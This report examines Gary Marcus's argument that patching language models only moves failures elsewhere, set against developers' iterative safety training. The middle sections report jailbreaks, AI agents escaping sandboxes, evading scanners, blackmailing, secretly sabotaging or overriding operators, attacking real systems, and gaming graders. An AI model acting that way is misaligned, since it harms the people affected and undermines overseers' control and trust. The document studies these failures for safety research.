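# Gary Marcus's whac-a-mole argument about patching language models

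## What Marcus claims about patching language models

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language before he turned to artificial intelligence. He is now among the best-known critics of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He founded and sold an AI company, writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*, and is professor emeritus at New York University, as Moriarty notes in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

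One of Marcus's oldest complaints is that patching an LLM, which means making a change meant to stop a failure from recurring, suppresses the symptom and leaves the cause alone, so another failure soon turns up somewhere else. This resembles whac-a-mole, the arcade game in which a player hammers one mole down and another pops up. The phrase is this report's description, not a quotation from Marcus, though a reader commenting on his newsletter did use it about hopes of getting general intelligence out of internet text.

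### Where a patch acts

Suppose a user asks an LLM how to get into a neighbour's email account.

Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. A network with only this training has no rule for answering questions about email accounts, so it continues the text in whatever way the wording makes likely. It gives instructions if the question resembles a post on a hacking forum and a scolding if it resembles a letter to an advice column.

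The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers, people say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those preferences. In the usual set-up, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A refusal that scores two points above a set of break-in instructions should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the LLM towards high-scoring answers. After enough training, it tends to decline the email request and may also decline similar ones. Most of the dispute about Marcus's argument concerns this carrying-over from training examples to new cases, which is called generalisation.

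When the model is deployed, the developer puts written instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. One line might forbid helping anyone break into accounts. The model processes that line as more text, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the request or the answer and blocks anything that looks harmful. Refusal training, written instructions and classifiers are all called guardrails.

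A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. The user still wants the neighbour's email, but frames the request so that it no longer looks like the cases the guardrails cover. Once the developer learns of the jailbreak, they can patch it by adding new comparisons to the RLHF data, adding a line to the system prompt, or retraining a classifier on the new wording. That wording then stops working, but Marcus expects the next one to get through.

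### From Band-Aids to a recall

Marcus was making the complaint before ChatGPT existed. In a November 2021 interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he said that the problem of toxic output from models like OpenAI's GPT-3 was "never going to be solved", and that "almost all the effort is on Band-Aids". He argued that a programmer can tell a database to return or leave out every record with a given postcode because the database stores postcodes as such. GPT-3 stores nothing that corresponds to "an answer that encourages suicide", so nobody can write a check that removes such answers. He mentioned a trial of GPT-3 as a crisis counsellor in which the system endorsed a user's suicidal thought.

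Marcus also said in 2021 that one could not give such a system an instruction at all. This soon looked wrong, because about a year later ChatGPT was routinely refusing crude requests. In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, published in February 2023, he conceded that the guardrails worked "most of the time". He now argued that the refusals depend on how closely a user's words match the words in two bodies of training text, one for the language model and one for RLHF, and involve no reasoning about right and wrong. As evidence he printed violent output that Shira Eisenberg had drawn from ChatGPT while probing it for faults, and medical and political misinformation that a software engineer, Shawn Oakley, had obtained.

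Then he predicted that OpenAI would patch the anomaly he had just published and that people would soon find others, "because the patches are invariably superficial". This is probably the clearest statement of the argument he has given. It is also a rather safe forecast, since a system with millions of users will almost certainly produce some new embarrassing error. A forecast of how often such errors would occur, or how bad they would be, would have told us more, but he gave no number.

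By 2024 jailbreaks had become Marcus's main example. In *an unending array of jailbreaking*, he granted that developers patch some of them but thought it very likely that there would always be more. He added a reason that does not depend on word association, which is that nobody knows exactly how LLMs work, so nobody can issue strong guarantees about them. That October, in *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese*, he complained that after years of jailbreaks the industry had "nothing like a robust response".

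Anthropic's system prompt gives its model Claude written instructions not to help anyone build biological weapons, but some jailbreaking was enough to get that help anyway. In *LLMs*, a June 2025 post, Marcus (2025) concluded that Claude does not really understand its instructions and cannot keep to them, and that "it is not getting better". In the same post, he discussed a chatbot that had invented details about a writer's work. He allowed that a newer reasoning model would likely do markedly better in that conversation, but said it would still hallucinate (present false statements as fact) in other ways. By his own account, then, particular failures do get fixed, but failures of the same kind persist.

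Marcus went further in two statements in December 2025. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he said on stage at a conference that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot get LLMs to hold to human instructions and values. He blamed their lack of world models, which are internal representations of things and how they behave. *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs* (Marcus, 2025), published on 14 December, cites experiments in which a small amount of odd retraining changed a model's behaviour far outside the retraining data, and describes the whole technology as "statistics without comprehension". For example, an LLM told that a man likes yellow is more likely than chance to make him a school bus driver, because the words often appear together. Marcus wrote that nobody would ever manage to patch "what is likely to be an endless list of vulnerabilities".

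In 2026 Marcus turned to agents, LLMs that act through software and the internet. On 10 October, after reports of incidents at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he compared agents to cars with defective brakes (Marcus, 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). On 24 November he returned to a line he had written on Christmas Day 2022, that LLMs are like bulls in a china shop, reckless and hard to control, and said it had been true of every model since (Marcus, 2026, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*).

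### The premises

Put together, these statements amount to something like the following argument.

1. An LLM works by association between words and has no concept of harm or of truth.
2. A patch adjusts the model's behaviour on a finite set of examples and does not supply the missing concept.
3. People can put an open-ended variety of inputs to the model.
4. Some inputs will therefore always fall outside what the patches cover, and failures will continue.
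5. A reliable system needs a different architecture, one that represents harm and truth explicitly.

A language model's possible inputs are open-ended. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 possible messages only twenty pieces long, more than any training set could list. But this alone doesn't settle whether patching can work, because a pocket calculator also faces more sums than anyone could list and gets them right by applying a rule. Finite training data doesn't settle much either. In the Carnegie Council interview, Marcus described an early experiment of his, published in *Science* in 1999, in which infants learned an abstract pattern from just two minutes of made-up syllables and noticed when the experimenters changed it.

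Marcus's argument depends on how LLMs generalise, which is an empirical question. He separates interpolation, handling new cases that lie near known ones, from extrapolation, handling cases that lie far away, and he says that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, as they did in the 1990s. His example is driving, where the system copes with most situations because they are familiar but fails in unfamiliar ones. If this holds for today's LLMs, a patch fixes only cases close to the reported failure, but if RLHF can teach something that carries over to distant cases, a patch covers far more than its examples. There is no agreed measure of how far a request lies from a training set as large as an LLM's, so it is easy to call every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation after the fact.

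The claim about concepts is harder to classify because it is partly empirical and partly depends on what one is willing to call a concept. Researchers can look inside a network for states that track harmfulness or truth across different wordings, and can test whether the model's behaviour follows them. Marcus usually infers from failures that a concept is absent. That inference seems weaker than he makes it sound, because a system could have a rough concept of harm and apply it unevenly, as people do. Improved performance does not change his view much either. In a 2022 reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, which the SSC Podcast (2022) quotes, he granted that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but saw no reason to think that the underlying lack of a model of the world had gone away. It is unclear what result would count against the premise.

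The argument also fits some guardrails better than others. In the 2023 essay, Marcus was writing about RLHF, which he called the only thing keeping ChatGPT from being worse. A safety classifier is separate from the model and has a narrower job, because it only has to recognise harm and doesn't also have to be helpful. It is still a network trained on finite examples, and it shares the weakness to the extent that it generalises badly from them. Marcus's evidence about refusals does not show how badly classifiers generalise, which would have to be tested separately.

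The conclusion that a new architecture is needed depends on showing both that no future training method could give an LLM what it lacks and that some other design would have it. A list of jailbreaks, however long, doesn't establish either claim.

### How strong a claim

Marcus draws conclusions of quite different strength from all this, sometimes within one piece.

Marcus's most modest claim is that some failures will always remain. He makes it in the 2024 post on jailbreaks and in Communications of the ACM, where he says that nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest, harmless or helpful. In *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, he supports it by citing Microsoft researchers, who had written that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". The claim is very likely true, but it is also true of operating systems, which need security patches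 year after year and which people sensibly keep using.

Marcus also claims that failures do not become rare enough. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on 9 September, Marcus (2026) calls LLMs "often spectacularly correct" and at other times, unpredictably, "bafflingly wrong, and never trustworthy". In 2021 he had given a sensible standard for "rare enough", which depends on the use: a bad book recommendation costs the reader about $25, while driving and medicine call for high reliability, meaning that the system consistently does what people ask across situations. This version of his argument is the most useful one to debate because measured failure rates bear directly on it.

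The premises do not establish that conclusion, though. There could be endlessly many inputs that make a model fail, yet only one in a billion of the inputs people actually send might be among them. That would be an excellent record for ordinary use, but it is less comforting when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker deliberately searches for those rare inputs.

Marcus's strongest claim, which Axios reported, is that LLMs cannot be aligned. Taken literally, this would mean that guardrails make no difference, which he had denied in 2023. A more charitable reading is that no amount of training makes an LLM follow its instructions reliably, which is not so far from the claim about rarity.

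| Text | Some failures always remain | Failures stay too common | LLMs cannot be aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie Council, November 2021 | Yes | Yes, for driving and medicine | Yes, as regards toxic language |
| Marcus, February 2023 | Yes | Yes, as regards misuse | Yes, with finite data |
| Marcus, 2024 | Yes, "very likely" | Not addressed | Yes, as regards security |
| Marcus, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Nearly: hope barely above zero |
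| Axios, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus, 14 December 2025 | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Yes, for LLMs so far | Yes | Left open |
| Marcus, October 2026 | Not addressed | Yes | Left open |
| Marcus, November 2026 | Not addressed | Yes | Left open |

Marcus's posts from the autumn of 2026 are more alarmed than the earlier ones but milder about whether LLMs can be fixed. In September he wanted developers either to make LLMs more reliable or to start over, and said that a ban could end once the leading companies had fixed their problems. In October he wanted agents off the market "until they can be fixed", and in November until the companies had adequate safety solutions. Calling for a temporary recall suggests that the product can be repaired. This isn't clear evidence of a retraction, though, because such a call has to name some condition for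 ending the recall, and the repair he has in mind could be to replace the LLM. The 2023 essay also expresses both hope and doubt about fixing these systems. It opens with an ethical guardrail that "will take years to perfect" and closes by dismissing the idea that anyone will align them with finite data.

### What he would build instead

In the June 2025 post, Marcus listed four options for society: keep adding data and richer prompts and hope for the best, shut LLMs down until someone solves their problems, hold companies responsible for major harms, or develop other architectures that can obey instructions. He put his hope in the last, but noted that few people want to fund it.

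Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and world models. In 2021 he described two kinds of knowledge: bottom-up knowledge, which is the correlations a network draws from raw data, and top-down knowledge of what things are and what they can do. Someone who sees ripples in a stream that look like a car does not conclude that a car is there, because they know cars don't float. Speaking with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he compared the combination to System 1 and System 2 in psychology, fast intuition and slow deliberation, and cautioned that even this combination will not be enough.

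In the case of the neighbour's email account, a network in such a design might propose an answer, and another component would then state explicitly what that answer would bring about, here access to an account without the owner's consent. A rule would forbid any answer with that result, however the user phrased the request. This looks much like an LLM followed by a safety classifier, but the rule applies to a stated consequence, while the classifier relies on learned resemblance.

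The difficulty lies in the middle step, translating free-flowing language into the explicit statement. If a neural network does the translating, a clever phrasing might cause it to mistranslate. Ben Goertzel, who also favours joining neural networks with symbolic rules, claims less for the approach than Marcus's rhetoric might suggest. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, prompted by the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he argues that such systems can be easier to defend. On that view, they would still have failures of their own, and the case for them would rest on having fewer.

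Marcus's more recent emphasis on determinism does not remove the difficulty. He pointed out in September 2026 that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website, but those are narrow tools that nobody asks to do anything and everything. Determinism only means that the same input always produces the same output, so a developer can switch off an LLM's random sampling and, computing quirks aside, get the same wrong answer every time.

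Marcus does not conclude from this that developers should stop patching. In an interview for PBS's *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he asked for industry standards like those in finance, with companies monitoring their agents and using the best available sandboxes, closed environments that keep a system off the internet. He wanted those standards to evolve over time, which is itself a way of making systems safer in rounds.

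## The case for iterative safety training

OpenAI and Anthropic make their models safer in rounds. They test or release a model, look for its failures, and change the training and safeguards before trying again. Both companies, like Marcus, expect to keep finding failures, but they disagree with him about how much each correction achieves.

The case for iterative safety training starts from how badly people predict what will go wrong. About two years after it began letting outside developers build on its models in June 2020, OpenAI reported that the misuse it had seen often differed from what it had feared most. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It contrasts this with treating a system far more cautiously than its apparent power warrants, as it did when it first withheld GPT-2. The argument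 assumes what OpenAI calls a "continuous world", in which AI improves in steps small enough for lessons about one system to apply to the next.

The effect of repeated safety training depends on how well each round generalises beyond the failures it targets. Ten rounds would cut the failure rate about a thousandfold if each halved it, but would barely change it if each removed only one bad input from an open-ended list.

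### A round at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one round of patching. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat system. The benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted there. In another task, it worked around a scanner that had blocked it, and wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this.

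OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Its researchers had noticed that models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, so they trained this one to remember them better. They also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When they replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be minor. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

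This is decent evidence that the process works on failures OpenAI has already seen. It is weaker evidence that the process will work on unfamiliar ones, because the replays came from the same incidents that shaped the safeguards, and OpenAI gave no rates. The replays also tested the monitor more than the retraining, while Marcus's argument is mainly about what training does to the model itself.

### Training a refusal and training a reason

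A developer might patch the jailbreak for the neighbour's email by training the model to refuse variations on that one phrasing. The model might then learn not to help people break into accounts, or it might learn only to refuse requests worded that way, because both lessons fit the training examples equally well.

Anthropic has tried to teach the reasons directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how they did it:

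1. They divide Claude's constitution, a document setting out the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have, into sections.
2. For each section, a Claude model writes a situation in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem, then improves it.
3. Claude drafts an answer, rereads the conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrites the answer to fit it better.
4. The researchers train a model on the finished conversations, in which the answers explain why one course of action is better than another.

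In one such conversation, a user might want to read a partner's messages because they suspect an affair. The answer would discuss privacy and consent, which also matter in the case of the neighbour's email, even though the user never asks how to break into anything.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The models learn from these by predicting text, as in their initial training, so the stories can change the behavior they predict for an AI character.

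Kutasov and colleagues think narrow training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. For a broader fault, they expect it to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". This is close to Marcus's own argument, but they think other kinds of training can do better, and they tested this on an experiment that he had cited against the industry.

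### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional situations where they could achieve their goals by doing harm. In one, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests is reading a company's email. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. The agent can accept the decision, object, or threaten to expose the affair. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and, in extreme cases, actions that could lead to someone's death.

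Models from every developer misbehaved at least some of the time. Marcus took this as evidence that the makers could not control their systems, and wrote that "nobody in the industry has a clue how to stop this from happening". In a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour agentic misalignment and attributed it to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The company knew of no such case in real use at the time.

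Kutasov and colleagues later traced the problem to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without examples of the model using tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour did not carry over well to agents. The researchers think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In one of the scenarios, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Much of what Marcus says about association fits it too. But if association caused the failure, better associations might correct it.

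The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
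| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row suggests that ordinary patching works poorly. The training situations closely resembled the tests and the model behaved well in every one, yet the rate fell by only about a third. The last row is the study's best evidence that training can carry over to different situations. In those conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, but the training still changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma of its own. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since leaving out the final rewriting step raised the rate to 19%.

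In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories, also cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Marcus could reply that advice about ethical dilemmas is still fairly close to the ethical dilemmas in the tests. This objection has some merit, because the researchers had no independent measure of how similar the two were. But the result contradicts his statement that nobody had a clue how to stop the blackmail, at least in this experiment.

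### Tests of a different kind

Anthropic's released models also improved. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but *Teaching Claude why*, a companion post from Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training instead. Newer models might also have read about the blackmail scenario, because it has been public since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem in their experiments by using models whose initial training came before the scenario was published.

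They also ran a broader automated assessment of their experimental models, covering many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than those trained on the look-alike temptations, and the best of all the models. This suggests that the gain extended beyond blackmail and similar misconduct.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures that the earlier tests had not covered. In simulations, models secretly altered code, helped to hide fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

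In the code scenario, an AI agent at a research lab has objected to an experiment and lost the argument, and the experiment is about to run. Each of 12 models went through the scenario 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. None of the five Claude models interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the team without permission in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in two, and both told the team each time.

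So a model can pass the blackmail test and still take decisions that belong to its operators. The lack of secret sabotage may not be due to Anthropic's training, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 committed none either. The sample is also small. A model that commits no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

The pattern of one failure disappearing and researchers finding four more fits Marcus's argument. But Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so they were likely to find new ones even if the models had become much safer. It would be better to search old and new models with equal effort and compare how quickly serious failures appear.

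### Narrow training with wide effects

In December 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one experiment, which Marcus described that month, they further trained a model on outdated bird names. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and presented the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. Marcus also described an earlier experiment by Evans's team, in which a model prompted to love owls produced lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers developed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

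Marcus read the December paper as proof that developers will never patch every vulnerability. He has a point, because someone checking a list of bird names would be unlikely to spot a safety problem. If harmless-looking data can change a model this much, developers can't assume that a correction will affect only the behaviour they meant to change.

But the experiments are also evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Old bird names and the telegraph have little in common except their period, which the model seems to have picked up on. A small training set changed its behaviour on topics far from the examples, and the case for iterative training depends on this being possible. The advice conversations may work in a similar way, with the model picking up a general character from particular answers.

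The experiments do not show that developers can reliably choose which general lesson a model learns. This is a more serious problem for iterative training than a failure to generalise, because a patch could work as intended and still make something else worse. Developers should therefore run a wide range of tests after every change, including tests unrelated to the original fault.

### The agent incidents of 2026

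The long-running OpenAI model had misbehaved with restrictions in place. The other widely reported incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and the test conditions make those incidents harder to interpret.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal when measuring what a model can do.

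These incidents therefore provide little evidence about how well the safeguards on released products work, but they provide some about training, since switching off a filter leaves the model's training in place. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault.

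The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies to some partners without cyber safeguards. It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic had used its improved safety training on every production model since Opus 4.5, so that training had not prevented this.

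The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in July. It was testing under what UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm followed. Another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for 2 of the 19 actions AISI recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

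AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. This counts against Marcus's claim that LLMs have no concept of harm, because the model could identify the harm when asked. But it supports his broader complaint about reliability, because being able to identify the harm often did not stop the model from attacking.

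Newer models did better in Anthropic's recreation of its own worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the self-serving reasoning behind these incidents, on a test it had kept out of training. A 30% rate is still high. Anthropic is unsure how far it applies to real life, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

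### Learning to game the grader

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026, he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Soon afterwards, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

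Part of Christiano's concern is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Marcus used the same image in 2021, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks models learn too little from their corrections, while Christiano fears they will learn very well how to satisfy whoever is grading them. If Christiano is right, test scores could improve each round without the underlying behaviour improving.

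Anthropic had published evidence of this problem ten weeks before the lectures, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). While training Claude Mythos Preview in February, its staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that hadn't mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The staff discarded three days of training and changed the exercises. In the spring, they flagged more than 10% of their training exercises for faults, including ways to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs.

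To see what such faults can do, the researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, it tried to break out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. Bad lessons from ordinary tasks had affected the model's behavior widely, much as the bird names did, but this time the developers could remove a cause instead of correcting each bad behavior separately. To do that, they have to find the faulty exercises, and Anthropic admits that it still misses some. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

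Christiano expects repairs to faulty rewards and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving within a year if development does not slow. Progress that fast would make it harder to rely on OpenAI's assumption that each system is enough like the last for earlier lessons to apply, and after a takeover people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

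## Whether ordinary errors disappear or reappear elsewhere

Most of an LLM's mistakes happen in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking it. If Marcus is right, a newer model will stop making the mistakes people complained about but will make others of the same kind. He and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in June 2022, using questions Marcus had published in 2020.

### The 2022 exchange

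Marcus asked OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue simple passages. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later in 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested the next model, GPT-3. In one of their passages, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the passage with "You are now dead."

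In *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 fifteen of the passages that earlier models had failed. The newer model counted three trophies, and it had the drinker take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. By his scoring, it got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, and four and a half of the six from the original GPT-3. He thought Marcus might still be right that these models lack something essential, but said none of the examples showed it, because the next model kept getting them right.

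In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the answers had improved but saw "zero qualitative change", since he thought the systems still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both expected new errors, but they disagreed about whether errors would keep getting rarer until hardly any were left. Alexander gave a 66% chance that some language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on practical reasoning before 2030.

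He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but the comparison makes a fair point about method, since nobody would infer from her wrong answers that she had no model of the world.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran all 80 of their examples, including those GPT-3 had originally got right. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs remain if two of six leave a log and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. Alexander could not have seen this because he had retested only failures, a method that can show progress where there is none. A model that answers each question correctly half the time at random will get about half of the questions it missed right on a second try, without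 having improved.

The full retest isn't very informative either, because it had so few questions that the results are consistent with both no improvement and a true gain of 15 percentage points. Davis and Marcus also scored strictly. They failed an answer that sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a soup spoon, because it added that the diner could ask for a fork if there were no spoons. This is a much smaller mistake than declaring the juice drinker dead, and they acknowledged that the errors had become subtler.

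### Learning the answers in advance

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered all fifteen of Alexander's questions correctly, according to *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By then the questions had been public for years, and OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. Marcus complained that, as a result, nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures.

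Some commenters on the post suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's questions, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that discussed them. One replied that those pages printed only GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied text wouldn't learn the right answers from them. This is only partly true, since Alexander's post had printed many correct answers. Another commenter reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which suggests a general improvement, though a couple of questions is very little evidence.

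The same argument came up over image generators. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly follow at least three of five awkward prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best generator of 2022 initially followed none of them. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed all five.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus replied that developers can build training data for any known problem, and that AI is full of "Band-Aid solutions" that work on one problem and not the next. He asked GPT-4o four times for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed every time. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o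 also handled other prompts about as hard as those in the bet.

If GPT-4o had learned only the published prompts, it should have failed on new ones of equal difficulty. Marcus's stage scene was harder, with more characters and oddities to keep straight, so it is better evidence of how much complexity the model could handle than of memorisation. The bet was also a weak test of reliability, because one correct picture out of ten was enough to pass a prompt.

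### Rare causes and long tasks

Errors can become much rarer while critics keep finding new ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes a week. Ten common causes produce half of them, at 50 a week each, and 990 rare causes produce the other half, at about one every two weeks each. If the developer fixes the ten common causes, users see half as many mistakes, but 990 of the original 1,000 causes remain, and a critic looking for a new failure will still find one fairly easily.

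From there, fixing causes one at a time becomes very slow. Each of the first ten fixes removed 50 mistakes a week, but each later fix removes about half a mistake, so halving the failure rate again would take another 495 fixes. Whac-a-mole is an accurate description of this stage unless one change can correct hundreds of rare causes together.

Even a low error rate can be too high for a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Halving the error rate raises that chance to 61%. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it is about 90%, and reaching 99% requires 99.99% accuracy per step. The difference between 99% and 99.9% per step would be much more noticeable to someone handing over a day's work than to someone asking single questions, who would hardly notice it.

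These figures apply only if the agent never corrects a mistake. If it corrects nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to about 90%, even though it makes as many mistakes at first. Correction doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. It may not help with a misunderstood task either, because the agent might check its work against the same misunderstanding.

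There is some evidence that checking helps. In early 2025 Marcus reported that the free version of ChatGPT had left states out of a table of US states. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, another LessWrong post, describes giving the same requests to o1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The model listed all fifty states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. The post attributes this to reasoning models' ability to double-check their work.

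A few months later, Marcus had a better example in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* describes an Apple study in which Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight.

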